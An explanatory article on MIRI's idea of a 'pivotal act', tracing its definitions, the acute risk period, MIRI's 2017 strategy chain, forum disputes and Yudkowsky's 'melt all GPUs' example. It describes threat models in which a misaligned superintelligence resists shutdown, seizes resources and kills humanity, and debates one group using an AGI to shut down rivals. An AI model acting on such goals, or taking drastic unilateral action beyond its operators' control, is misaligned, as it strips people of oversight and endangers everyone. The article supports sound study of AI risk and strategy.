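# Pivotal acts and the "melt all GPUs" example

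## The danger a pivotal act was meant to end

In AI safety, a pivotal act is an action, made possible by an advanced AI, that stops the next AI someone builds from destroying the world. The idea comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and chiefly from its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. His usual example was an AI that builds tiny machines to melt every graphics processing unit (GPU) on Earth, though he said he did not recommend doing it. Developers train and run most large AI systems on these chips.

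MIRI has worked on the risks of advanced AI for over two decades and considers itself one of the founders of AI alignment research. The idea of a pivotal act comes from an earlier period, when MIRI thought the most likely way to avoid the danger involved building an AGI. MIRI now tries to persuade governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI, 2024).

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans do. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger says that by general intelligence he usually means whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, even though evolution never selected them for either. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines a superintelligence as an AI that can substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity, including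 science, economics and war.

Alignment means making an AI reliably do what its builders intend, and at minimum without killing everyone. In practice, MIRI worried about that minimum. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky wrote that he was asking only for a significant chance of any survivors. He thought the problem was solvable in principle, and guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

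### Why MIRI expected extinction

MIRI's *The Problem*, a later introduction for general readers, explains the reasoning in detail, starting from the claim that AI progress will not stop at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many GPUs. MIRI also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days went from knowing nothing to outplaying every human at the board game Go. MIRI therefore expects superintelligence soon after AGI.

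Such a system would very probably pursue goals, in a sense that doesn't require feelings or desires. To finish a long, complicated task in an unpredictable world, a system has to keep steering towards the same result whatever gets in its way. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plan whenever the opponent blocks it but keeps trying to win. If a system like that acted in the real world, people trying to switch it off or change its goal would be another obstacle.

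The argument depends mainly on the claim that the AI would have the wrong goals. Developers train a modern AI until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals down, and they have no method for checking which goals the training has produced. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans purely for passing on their genes but produced creatures that crave sugar and invent junk food. Testing is of limited help because good behaviour by a system that cannot take over is weak evidence of how a system that can would behave, so developers would have to get the goals right the first time they built a system capable of taking over.

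There are three reasons to expect a superintelligence with the wrong goal to kill everyone, rather than just cause a great deal of trouble. First, almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter, energy and control, and humans need the same matter and energy to stay alive. Second, humans could build another superintelligence with different goals, which gives the existing one a reason to remove them. Third, even an AI with nothing to fear from people might cover the Earth with machinery so fast that the waste heat made the planet uninhabitable within months.

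MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction, without an aggressive policy response soon, above 90 percent. The scientists it quotes in support are less sure. Geoffrey Hinton has suggested 10 percent over twenty years and, in April 2024, more than 50 percent; Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, said somewhere between 10 and 90 percent. Such a wide range suggests how little anyone can measure the risk. The hardware comparison is solid enough, but Go, unlike science or war, has fixed rules and lets a program practise against itself without limit. The claim about goals depends on a gap in the field's methods that research might close. Kraus (2025) also regards the matter as open in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares.

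The case for a pivotal act can hold even if the risk is much lower than 90 percent, because the world may have to take that risk many times.

### Why one safe AGI does not end the danger

Even if the first group to build an AGI aligns it, so that it does what they ask and everyone survives, a less careful group may then build another. The existence of a safe AGI does not by itself prevent the second group from killing everyone.

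In a September 2021 chat with anonymous guests, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky described how he expected this to go. The systems he had in mind become more capable when their owner adds computing power, so one owner adding too much is enough for disaster. In his example, DeepMind gets AGI first and does not turn it up to a dangerous level. A year later somebody else has it, perhaps Anthropic, which he could imagine also holding back. After another two years it starts to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal the code from each other. Even if the first three groups hold back, he wrote, the fourth will turn its system up too far. He put the time between the first AGI and the fatal one at something like 3 months or 2 years.

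One guest objected that nobody wants an unaligned AGI. The guest argued that people want the benefits of automated intelligence, and whoever has the safe AGI could supply them. Yudkowsky answered that many developers would be eager to build an unsafe AGI because it looked exciting or profitable and they did not expect it to destroy the world.

Dewey (2015) stated the same worry in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* without relying on guesses about particular companies. He argued that if each AI project carries some risk of catastrophe, humanity's chances of survival decay exponentially until the period of risk is over. If each project carries an independent risk *p*, the chance of surviving *n* projects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10 percent, that is 35 percent after ten projects and 12 percent after twenty.

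Making every project somewhat safer slows this decay but doesn't stop it. It stops only if someone ends the run of risky projects, or if the risk per project falls towards zero fast enough for the survival curve to level off. In effect, the guest in the chat was betting that the risk would fall, and Yudkowsky was betting against that.

A pivotal act was meant to end what MIRI calls the acute risk period. Bensinger describes this as the time when someone could destroy the world as soon as they work out how to build AGI, or as soon as hardware reaches the necessary scale. It ends when nobody can destroy the world with AGI any more. Some people use the phrase more loosely. *Acute Risk Period*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate, covers every means of destroying civilisation, including nuclear war, and extends the period until humanity has spread across the stars.

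### MIRI's chain of 2017

In a December 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI described how the acute risk period might end. Under the heading "Strategic background", MIRI (2017) listed eight steps. It worked backward from the outcome it wanted, asking for the most likely way that outcome could come about, then asking the same about each answer until it reached something people could do now. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), from earlier that year, reported that its staff had shortened their AGI timelines but still gave medium-to-high probability to a world without AGI in 2035.

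MIRI's reasoning starts from the goal of a good long-run future for all sentient beings. MIRI thought that people could say very little with confidence about what such a future would look like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in a particular vision would probably make catastrophic mistakes. On this view, a good future requires a *stable period* in which people can improve their judgement and solve the alignment problem for AGIs that act on their own. A stable period requires ending the acute risk period, since people who expect the world to end soon will make irreversible decisions in a hurry.

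MIRI expected that someone would need a *risk-mitigating technology* to end the acute risk period. It wrote that several plausible future technologies could do this, but named none of them. In the discussion of *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, a follow-up to the appeal, a reader asked which ones it meant, and guessed whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) and the enhancement of human intelligence. According to an earlier reply in the same discussion, some of these topics were sensitive, and MIRI had gone back and forth about how to discuss them. In politics, ideas that are hard to raise for this reason are said to fall outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that someone can make in public without others dismissing them as unthinkable.

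MIRI believed that the most likely way to get such a technology in time was to have an AGI develop it, because it expected AGI to arrive before anything else that could end the risk period. According to a blunt version of this reasoning in the discussion of *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, humans could build advanced nanotechnology without AGI, and should put a lot of resources into trying, but misaligned AGI will probably destroy them before they get there "the hard way".

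MIRI wanted this AGI to be a *task AGI*, which carries out limited tasks set by its operators, rather than one that runs the world on its own judgement. MIRI expected that a reasonably small set of science and engineering tasks would be enough. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on a site where Yudkowsky and others wrote up alignment concepts, contrasts a task AGI with a "Sovereign", an AGI that pursues long-term goals autonomously. Operators can question a task AGI before and during the work, its tasks come to an end, and nobody has to give it a complete description of human values. Telling an AGI how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but plausibly easier than telling it everything that matters. The entry describes the improvement as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also warns that the people giving the orders face a continuing temptation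 to misuse that power.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, doubted that the limited task was the easier target. Commenting under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), she argued that "what this agent wants" may have a fairly short mathematical description, whereas "do this without undesirable side effects" is much more complex because it requires defining "undesirable side effects". Yudkowsky replied that human wants are not given as a simple mathematical function. He added that developers would have to infer them from data gathered at safe levels of intelligence, then apply them to options available only at dangerous levels, with human judges whom the system could fool. If Kosoy is right, this chain of argument no longer supports preferring a task AGI, but the acute risk period would still need to be ended.

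The task AGI should also be a *minimal aligned AGI*, meaning an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period. MIRI expected alignment to be very hard, and expected every further capability to make it harder. In *Minimality principle* (October 2017), Yudkowsky wrote that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan for keeping the next ones from destroying the world six months later. By "least dangerous" he meant the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking by the AGI, even if another plan has fewer steps that look risky in the ordinary sense. Keeping an AGI limited is itself a research problem because, as Yudkowsky pointed out in *Limited AGI*, a system can often derive an ability in one domain from more general abilities.

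MIRI thought such a system could be built by a project that had a technological lead and thoroughly understood its own system. The lead had to be long enough for the project to spend a substantial amount of time on safety while competitors were still behind. The developers should be able to explain what each part of the system is working on and why the parts are safe together. The project also had to keep its research secret, put alignment first and have what MIRI called "trustworthy command". In the follow-up discussion, this meant, among other things, that the whole chain of command understands the danger and that non-technical managers will not object if the technical leaders need to delete the code. MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions.

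The last step is that understanding that deep requires designs that permit it. Leading developers would have to steer early towards kinds of AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align. MIRI expected most other kinds to take years of extra work to align after the fact, which is too long for a project with a lead of months.

MIRI expected that a technology would be necessary to end the acute risk period, but it was less sure that the technology would come from AGI, which it called only the most likely source. Expecting a technology leaves out an agreement among states to stop building AGI, and MIRI gave no argument against such an agreement in the appeal. Dewey had named international coordination as one of four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the risk period, along with an autonomous "sovereign" AI, a project that uses AI's power, and some other decisive technological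 advantage. MIRI had recommended his paper as background reading a few months before the appeal.

### Two misreadings and a footnote

The eight steps were a forecast of what MIRI would be least surprised to see, assuming things went well. Some readers mistook them for MIRI's organisational plan. MIRI was not trying to develop AGI. Its research addressed the last step by trying to clear up basic confusions about reasoning and decision-making, so that future developers could choose designs they could align.

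In the phrase "minimal aligned AGI", "minimal" describes the system's capabilities. Others read it as "minimally aligned AGI" and concluded that MIRI was telling developers to do the least alignment work they could get away with and then deploy. MIRI wanted developers to make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and also give it no more ability than the job needs. When a reader asked whether a project with an unsolved safety problem could run its system at a small scale, the answer was that anyone who had to rely heavily on that was probably in a really bad state already. A good design should fail safely even if the system turns out much smarter than its builders intended.

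The footnote is easy to miss. MIRI called the chain its "mainline" success scenario and added that there were other paths to good outcomes, less probable in its view but still probable enough for the global community to put marginal resources into them. It did not list them. They could matter a good deal, because a chain of likely links can be an unlikely chain. If each of the seven links between the eight steps held in 80 percent of the good futures that had got that far, the whole chain would describe only about 21 percent of good futures. (The 80 percent is purely for illustration; MIRI gave no figures.)

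Yudkowsky's later statements were more pessimistic. In the 2021 chat, he saw "no obvious winnable position" for a handful of coordinated projects, or even for a handful of major governments unwilling to risk nuclear war over the issue. By 2022, he was saying that humanity had to carry out a pivotal act to survive.

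## What counts as a pivotal act

Whether humanity needs a pivotal act depends on what the term covers, and people have used it in at least three ways. Yudkowsky originally defined it in the 2015 Arbital entry *Pivotal act* as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The opposite is an existential catastrophe, an event that will make a large negative difference on the same timescale.

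The billion-year timescale shows how much is at stake. A cure for a disease might save millions of lives, but if an AI kills everyone twenty years later, the cure makes no difference in the long run. The timescale is hard to use as a test, though, because nobody can trace an action's effects that far. Almost anything, even a missed train, might change who is alive in a thousand years. The entry also describes a pivotal act more practically, as one that upsets "the current gameboard". Such an act either ensures that humanity wins or drastically raises the probability of winning, where winning means getting most of the value that the future could hold.

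### How the meaning changed

In the first version of the entry, "pivotal" covered large differences, whether good or bad. Its list of pivotal events included an unaligned AI taking over the universe and the enhancement of human intelligence. Yudkowsky proposed "pivotal achievement" for the good events, but few people adopted the term.

This made some ordinary questions hard to answer. For example, the difficulty of the easiest pivotal act depends on whether destroying the world counts, because destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. In conversation, people mostly used "pivotal act" for good actions, usually ones that would end the acute risk period. On 16 November 2021, a participant in a LessWrong discussion rewrote the Arbital entry to match this usage, with Yudkowsky's agreement. "Pivotal act" now covers only the good kind, "existential catastrophe" covers the bad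 kind, and "astronomically significant event" covers both.

The rewriting also shortened the test by removing a clause that let an event count as pivotal just because it changed the conditions that decide between a win and a loss. Under the new wording, an event must settle a win or make one drastically more likely. One of the entry's examples, about researchers who have their minds copied onto computers, still reflects the old idea, and later arguments over the term often return to that example.

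People who met the term elsewhere had to guess its meaning. *Pivotal act*, an entry on a reader's personal wiki, gives a definition labeled as a guess, saying the term may mean something that lets a single entity take over the world or that prevents others from achieving AGI. The entry lists whether destroying the world also counts as a point to clarify.

### What the guard is for

Yudkowsky made "pivotal act" a guarded term. *Guarded definition*, another Arbital entry, explains that people guard a term by reserving it for a narrow use when they expect others to stretch it. Stretching it after that is "an unusually strong discourtesy". In the entry's example, Alice wants an evolutionary biology programme to fund her study of shoppers choosing food in a supermarket. She argues that this is natural selection, since people are part of nature and they are selecting. Bob then coins "ecologically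 natural selection" for things like birds breeding in the wild. If Alice then claims that supermarkets are an instance of that as well, she is breaking the rules of the discussion.

Yudkowsky expected the pressure to broaden the term "pivotal act" to come from people looking for research money. Suppose a funder worried about extinction offers grants for "AI safety". An applicant would rather write about self-driving vehicles putting truck drivers out of work than about how to make something smarter than humans safe, because the first paper is far easier to finish. The applicant can argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slower growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that this hostility makes an AI arms race harder to avoid. Each link might be true, but truck drivers' jobs are one of many influences on growth, and growth is one of many influences on peace, so the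 paper will hardly change anyone's chance of survival. Yudkowsky called this a bait and switch, because the prospect of extinction attracts the money, which then goes to work that has little to do with extinction.

The guard blocks the general form of this argument, in which someone calls a thing pivotal because it contributes to a broad good that many other things also contribute to. Mathematics, economic growth and friendliness between nations are examples of such goods. Yudkowsky accepted that the rule would be unnecessary if people could reliably quantify how much each project changes the odds, but he thought that unlikely. He also considered the objection that the hardest problems may be too hard to make progress on. He answered that the paper on truck drivers still wouldn't be worth writing unless there were no other neglected, solvable problems with a larger effect on the far future.

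The guard matters for designing AI as well as for handing out grants. According to Arbital, the central problem in building a deliberately limited AI is to find a pivotal act for which an AI that can do that act, but not certain other things, is much safer to build. The problem would be trivial if the act didn't have to be pivotal, since Google Maps is perfectly safe, and so is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. If "pivotal" meant "helpful", Google Maps would qualify, since it might help alignment researchers get to work faster.

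### The deck of cards

The Arbital entry explains the idea with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for bad ones. The many other cards are lesser AI systems, such as chess programs, stock-trading systems and voice assistants. Someone deals through the deck until an ace or some other card that ends the game turns up.

Yudkowsky was answering people who argued that companies will build voice assistants rather than general AI because that is what consumers want. He thought companies might well build voice assistants first, but that wouldn't prevent anyone from building a general AI later, so the outcome would still be undecided.

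A card that changes the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red is pivotal, even though the game goes on. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal. A card that slows the dealing by 1 percent, or that adds or removes a card other than an ace, is neither pivotal nor a catastrophe.

If the deck contains *r* red aces and *b* black ones in random order, the chance that the first ace is red is *r*/(*r* + *b*). This chance doesn't depend on the number of other cards or the speed of dealing. Raising the chance of a good result from 10 to 90 percent changes the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, while raising it from 50 to 51 percent changes them from 1:1 to about 1.04:1.

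The joker in Yudkowsky's card analogy permanently prevents anyone from drawing an ace, meaning that no one can ever build a superintelligence. He called this card astronomically significant but not necessarily good, because it also rules out the benefits of a good superintelligence.

The 51 percent card shows that an action can be well worth taking without being pivotal. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. The entry gives no threshold between the two cases, so it's unclear whether a card that moves the odds from 50 to 70 percent would be pivotal.

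The result about speed assumes that the share of red aces stays the same however long the dealing takes. If people use the extra time for alignment research, some black aces might turn red. This hardly matters for a 1 percent slowdown, which gives researchers about five more weeks over ten years, but it could matter a lot for a ten-year delay.

### The cases on Arbital's list

The most detailed case starts with an AI that obeys instructions and can build molecular machines, but whose makers have barred it from modelling human minds in any detail. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them on computers at high speed, with as little error as possible. They use the device to upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers get more than 27 years to think for each day that passes outside. They would have 2,500 years in three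 months, which is the shorter of Yudkowsky's two guesses for the time between the first AGI and a fatal one.

Yudkowsky counted this as a pivotal act even though the researchers might fail to solve alignment, because the device would give them practically unlimited time to check their work instead of a rushed race against the rest of the world. The uploads also pass the test that the paper on truck drivers fails, since they would not exist without the device and so aren't one contribution among many.

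Brain scanning also appears among the catastrophes. If a complete, very detailed scan revealed how the cortex and cerebellum compute, someone might quickly build an unaligned AI that works the same way. So the same technology could lead to a pivotal act or an existential catastrophe, depending on how people use the scan.

The list of pivotal acts also includes a task AGI that prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences. Melting every GPU was meant as an example of this. According to the entry, in "the nice case" the prevention is only temporary and causes only acceptable collateral damage. Molecular machines count only if they give the operators a direct route to another act on the list, such as uploading people or stopping hostile AIs.

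The entry puts three ways of making people smarter in different categories. Enhancement that makes the best enhanced humans significantly smarter than anyone alive today is a potential pivotal act. A widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 is a borderline case. A very expensive method that adds the equivalent of 5 IQ points, and doesn't work reliably on people who are already very smart, is not astronomically significant. The entry gives no reasons for this ranking, but it makes sense if the ability of the very best researchers limits alignment research. The gene therapy would do far more for most people but might not help those researchers at all.

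The theorem-proving oracle is an example of a very intelligent AI that achieves very little. Yudkowsky imagined a dialogue about an AI so untrustworthy that its keepers restrict it more and more, until it can only output proofs of theorems they chose beforehand, in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (the standard axioms of mathematics). A simple program checks each proof and then deletes it, so the AI can't use the text to manipulate anyone. The keepers learn only that the theorem has a proof, and Yudkowsky knew of no theorem for which that information would save the world. The oracle might speed up mathematics, and mathematics might help with alignment, but this is again an argument from a large pool. He left open that a reader might think of a clever use for the oracle, in which case MIRI would have made it a research priority.

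Arbital's list of events that are not astronomically significant includes making a billion dollars on the stock market, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and even a cure for cancer. Each would be an achievement, but it would leave the world in as much danger from AI as before. Bad events can also fall short of astronomical significance. If self-driving cars malfunctioned all at once and deliberately ran people over, many people would die but humanity would survive, so this would not be an existential catastrophe.

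The other borderline case is a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies. The entry gives no reason for this classification either. One plausible reason is that the monitoring would not solve alignment and would protect people only as long as the government lasted and its inspectors knew what to look for. But if the government lasted long enough for researchers to solve alignment, it would do what the fifty uploads do, only more slowly.

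### Three definitions in use

Arbital defines a pivotal act by how much it improves the odds of a good future. Others define it by whether it ends the acute risk period. For example, *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (Johannes Mayer, 2023) describes a pivotal act as one that gets humanity out of the danger zone and into a position from which it can flourish.

Under the narrowest definition, a pivotal act shuts down rival AGI projects. In *Pivotal act intentions*, Andrew Critch (2022) criticises the idea that a team with an aligned AGI should use it to forcibly shut down all other AGI projects, even if nonviolently. Common usage is similar. According to AISafety.info's introductory entry *What are "pivotal acts"?*, the term typically means a unilateral action that uses powerful AI to reduce the risk significantly, usually by delaying AI progress or limiting who can build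 dangerous systems.

The same entry reports that Yudkowsky meant the term only for acts that involve powerful AI. In that sense, an attack on an AI laboratory by people would not be a pivotal act, though it might be in looser use. But the definition on Arbital doesn't mention AI, and the list there includes enhanced humans without requiring an AI to enhance them. Yudkowsky gave a practical reason for the connection in the 2021 chat, where he argued that if a sufficient act didn't require superintelligence, people could do it now, and he knew of no such act. Someone could accept the definition and still disagree with this claim about what humans can do.

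The table applies the definitions strictly to six cases. Four of the answers in the Arbital column come from Arbital's list. The other two, for destroying the GPUs and for the persuasive article, are inferences from Arbital's definition.

| Case | Greatly improves the odds (Arbital) | Ends the acute risk period | Shuts down all other AGI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty researchers uploaded at 10,000 times speed | Yes | Not by itself | No |
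| An AI prevents all hostile superintelligences for as long as necessary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI destroys every GPU once, then switches off | Only if people use the delay well | No | Yes, for a while |
| An article teaches every AI developer how to avoid building a misaligned AGI | Yes | Yes, if nobody wants to build one on purpose | No |
| A world government monitors dangerous technology | Borderline | Yes, if the monitoring works and lasts | No, since it doesn't use an AGI |
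| A cure for cancer | No | No | No |

The definitions differ most clearly in the example of the fifty uploaded researchers. When the researchers start work, every other company is still training its own systems, so nobody has shut down a rival. The acute risk period also continues, and it ends only if the researchers solve alignment and somebody then uses the solution to protect the world.

Mayer still counts uploading as a pivotal act, but his example is more extreme. He imagines uploading himself, running a million times faster, making copies and editing his own brain. He thinks he could then probably gain enough control over the world to remove the danger, or just solve alignment. His example therefore qualifies because of a prediction about what the upload would do next, and the outcome depends heavily on who is uploaded. A commenter didn't trust an arbitrary uploaded person to be wise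 enough, and Mayer replied that there were fewer than ten people he would be really confident in uploading.

The article in the table is also Mayer's example. It would be so clear and spread so widely that everyone who read it would understand alignment too well to build a misaligned AGI by accident. He used it to show that a pivotal act doesn't have to put anyone in charge of the world. He also counted a global institution that regulates AI effectively as a pivotal act, although he thought it would need a great deal of control over the world.

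An AI that destroys the world's GPUs and then switches off has the opposite problem to the uploads. It shuts down every project, but people would build more GPUs, as a commenter under Mayer's post pointed out.

Because of these differences, an argument for or against one pivotal act may not apply to another. If Critch is right that nobody should plan to shut down rivals by force, that doesn't rule out uploading researchers, which leaves rivals alone. In the comments on his follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a reader named fast-running copies of the best thinkers as an alternative to melting all GPUs. Likewise, a good argument for uploading researchers doesn't justify attacking other projects.

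People also disagree about whether a pivotal act has to be a single action. Another commenter under Mayer's post disliked the term because it implies a single action, when many actions by humans and AIs over months or years might reduce the risk. Mayer replied that any sequence of actions can be treated as one. He can define a plan with steps *X*, *Y* and *Z* as ω = [*X*, *Y*, *Z*] and call ω the act. What matters to him is that the plan saves humanity with very high probability.

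This reply works, but it makes the term much weaker. If any plan that works counts as a pivotal act, then "humanity needs a pivotal act" means only that humanity needs a plan that works, which nobody disputes. The claim becomes controversial when it means that one group must use an AGI to stop all the others.

### The dispute over loose usage

Raemon (2022) complained in the LessWrong post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* that people were using “pivotal act” for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. He had only started hearing the term in 2020, and it spread quickly after MIRI published its 2021 conversations. He thought most people had picked it up from context without reading the Arbital entry.

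One commenter replied that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a second step. A six-year delay is enough if somebody has another plan that will succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after the first AGI. Otherwise the delay has to last as long as necessary, and this commenter thought all the pivotal acts Yudkowsky had proposed were of that kind. Raemon answered that the people he had in mind didn't have a second step, and that some seemed surprised when he told them they needed one. Another commenter's usual example was to delay AGI by ten years and spend the time solving alignment. He expected alignment to be much easier once people knew what AGI looked like, but not easy enough to solve within the roughly six-month lead he thought OpenAI had at the time.

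This exchange supplies what the card example leaves out. The value of a delay depends on what people do with it, so nobody can tell whether a ten-year delay would be pivotal without knowing how hard alignment is.

Other commenters objected to the term itself. One wanted people to stop using it, partly because it divides actions too sharply into those that save the world and those that don't. Raemon, who described himself as confused about AI strategy in general, was fairly sympathetic, but thought that people who disliked the concept should avoid the term rather than dilute its meaning. He also thought the concept captured an important point, that many vague plans sound helpful but would not end the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them. The commenter who wanted to drop the term agreed that it was worth asking how a plan is supposed to end in safety, but didn't accept that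 small changes generally fail to add up.

Another participant argued that "pivotal act" invites exaggeration because it sounds like a phrase a journalist might use, and that a duller name such as "gigayear benefit" would have needed less protection from misuse. Raemon mostly agreed that people who invent jargon should choose words that keep their meaning in ordinary conversation. Someone else thought any such effort would fail and that writers should just explain what they mean each time.

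The angriest response came from a reader who gave up on the Arbital entry after a few paragraphs. The reader objected that calling something a discourtesy on a web page doesn't make it rude, because rudeness depends on much wider agreement. The entry also describes how "AI alignment researchers" use the term, which the reader suspected meant about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. The reader called this "frame control", roughly an attempt to steer how other people see a subject without saying so openly. Raemon thought this was an overreaction, pointing out that Yudkowsky had written the entry as background reading on an unfinished site. He added that it made little sense to discuss Yudkowsky's idea while refusing to find out what he meant by it.

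The reader was right about the discourtesy, since a norm can't bind people who have never heard of it. But that complaint is about manners, and changing the odds from 10 to 90 percent is still a much larger change than moving them from 50 to 51, whatever people call it.

Even people who tried to protect the narrow meaning sometimes got it wrong. In October 2024, a LessWrong writer used "pivotal act" in a post title to mean shutting down all competing AI projects, and argued that this might not buy much time. A commenter cited the Arbital entry and objected that an act must buy ample time to be pivotal. Another commenter quoted the entry's example of fifty uploaded researchers, which counts as pivotal without stopping anyone else's project. The objector marked his agreement with the correction. The writer renamed the post anyway, and LessWrong's index page, *Pivotal Acts*, lists it under a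 title that avoids the term.

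## What "melt all GPUs" was meant to show

The "melt all GPUs" example comes from a Discord conversation between Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky on 5 September 2021. Ngo, whose job at the time was to plan how to govern AI, suspected that alignment would be easier than Yudkowsky thought. Soares moderated, and MIRI published the transcript that November.

Ngo began by asking which AIs Yudkowsky had in mind when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky answered that the first groups to get AGI would have to use it to keep later groups from destroying the world, and that he wanted the least dangerous, most easily aligned way of doing that. Every act he knew of that was powerful enough lay outside the Overton window, so he gave an example he didn't favour: "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." Much of the difficulty is in the word "only", because the machines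 have to leave everything else alone.

### From "melt" to "burn"

Yudkowsky described the act in more detail in a comment under the published conversation. A reader had brought up a nuclear attack on every chip factory on Earth, which Yudkowsky didn't count as pivotal because people would rebuild the factories within a generation. He would count nanomachines that melt all the "GPU farms" (large clusters of connected chips) and then prevent anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU. That would suspend AGI development until somebody chose to lift the ban.

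In this fuller version, the operators start with an AGI aligned well enough that they can give it the order. The AGI designs microscopic machines that can copy themselves, so a small first batch can multiply enough to cover the planet. The machines spread through the open air and survey the Earth's surface for GPU farms, without hurting people or damaging vital infrastructure. They melt the chips they find, then stay in place and stop anyone from connecting new ones. Whether this would stop AGI and who would give the order are separate questions.

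The comment narrows the target, since a single graphics card in someone's home could survive, but it also extends the act over time. At least one reader had taken "melt the GPUs" to mean destroying the chips once, but agreed that the longer version would be strong enough and would take an extreme level of capability.

In June 2022, point 6 of *AGI Ruin* changed the phrase to "burn all GPUs". The change of verb doesn't matter, and Yudkowsky wrote "shut down" a few sentences later. He left out the ban on new systems. He now called the example "a mild overestimate" of what somebody would have to do, whereas in 2021 he had said that its power level seemed about right to him. He also turned it into a question to ask anyone who proposes a way of aligning AI.

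### How powerful, and how unthinkable

Yudkowsky used the example to convey both how powerful a pivotal act must be and how far outside the Overton window it lies.

On power, he told Ngo that an AI would have to be noticeably better than humans at molecular-scale engineering. Otherwise he would have been gathering the smartest people he could find and doing the job directly. He couldn't think of anything that someone only slightly smarter than a human could do to change the situation, apart from building an aligned AI, which he had already tried to get people to do.

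Yudkowsky also thought that designing nanomachines was one of the less dangerous jobs for a superhuman AI. Ngo had suggested having an AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this would require the AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, both of which he considered more dangerous than nanotechnology. He argued that anyone able to get an AI to do alignment research safely could get it to do some easier pivotal act first.

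Ngo asked how designing such machines differs from predicting how proteins fold, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could already do. Yudkowsky thought a lot might depend on the answer, because if the two were the same kind of problem, people could perhaps build the nanomachines with an AlphaFold 3 that was as safe as AlphaFold 2.

Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to this in a later conversation. Ngo asked what the finished knowledge would look like, and Yudkowsky pointed to *Nanosystems*, Eric Drexler's book on molecular machinery, with any errors corrected. He said that getting there would take new abstract concepts, which AlphaFold lacks and has no machinery for inventing. A system doing this design work would have to throw out generalisations that had worked before, find new ways to represent its questions, decide which questions to ask and plan how to answer them. It would have to do this where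 developers can't train it on a billion examples, because real tests are expensive and simulations even more so. Yudkowsky asked why a system that could do all this would fail to notice that the world contains humans, or the system itself.

Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he still expected people to find cleverer ways to get work out of narrow systems, for instance by training a second system to make up for missing simulations. Yudkowsky replied that the same shortage of data would affect the second system's training. He admitted that the language model GPT-3 was some evidence against him, since it had got further by learning shallow patterns than he expected. He couldn't absolutely rule out an AI scientist that has ten thousand shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. In the September conversation, he had called a nanoengineer of roughly this kind one of the more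 plausible miracles anyone could name in advance.

So the example's power level depends on a guess about what kind of thinking science requires, and in 2021 neither man had a system much more capable than GPT-3 to test that guess on. If an AI learned to invent new fields of engineering without modeling people any more than AlphaFold does, melting all GPUs would still be a huge act, but the AI needed for it would be far less dangerous than Yudkowsky supposed.

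The second measure is political. Yudkowsky wanted to show how drastic a sufficient act would be without having to defend any particular plan. If someone reacted with "How dare you?!", he could answer that he didn't plan to do it. He made the same point in his comment under the conversation, where he spoke of giving indignant "children" reassuring reasons why nobody would melt all the GPUs in real life.

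This reassurance is limited. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the act he actually had in mind was also outside the Overton window. He rejected the GPU version because it would be too hard to align, which doesn't address the objection to one group imposing its will on everybody else. A commenter on *AGI Ruin* worried that somebody might actually try to burn the GPUs with an AGI that was neither aligned nor powerful enough to do it without catastrophic damage. The commenter also thought the example made people in AI safety look like supervillains.

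### Why he would not do it

Yudkowsky's engineering objection is that the machines would have to operate everywhere. The operators of a sealed laboratory know what is in it, but machines in the open air would encounter bacteria, hospitals, power stations and many kinds of electronics that their designer may never have considered, and they would have to handle all of them correctly. He called this "needlessly difficult to align" because he thought other acts would achieve the same result with fewer things to get right.

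A reader of Ngo and Yudkowsky asked why building machines to melt GPUs should be much harder than making self-driving cars. The reader suggested training the machines to recognise GPUs, having them move by simple rules, limiting the materials they can use to copy themselves, and perhaps steering them by remote control. Someone replied that the system that needs to be aligned is the AI that designs the machines. The reader accepted this, but thought that people could still check the designs in simulations and isolated environments, and that the AI might need to know only some physics and chemistry.

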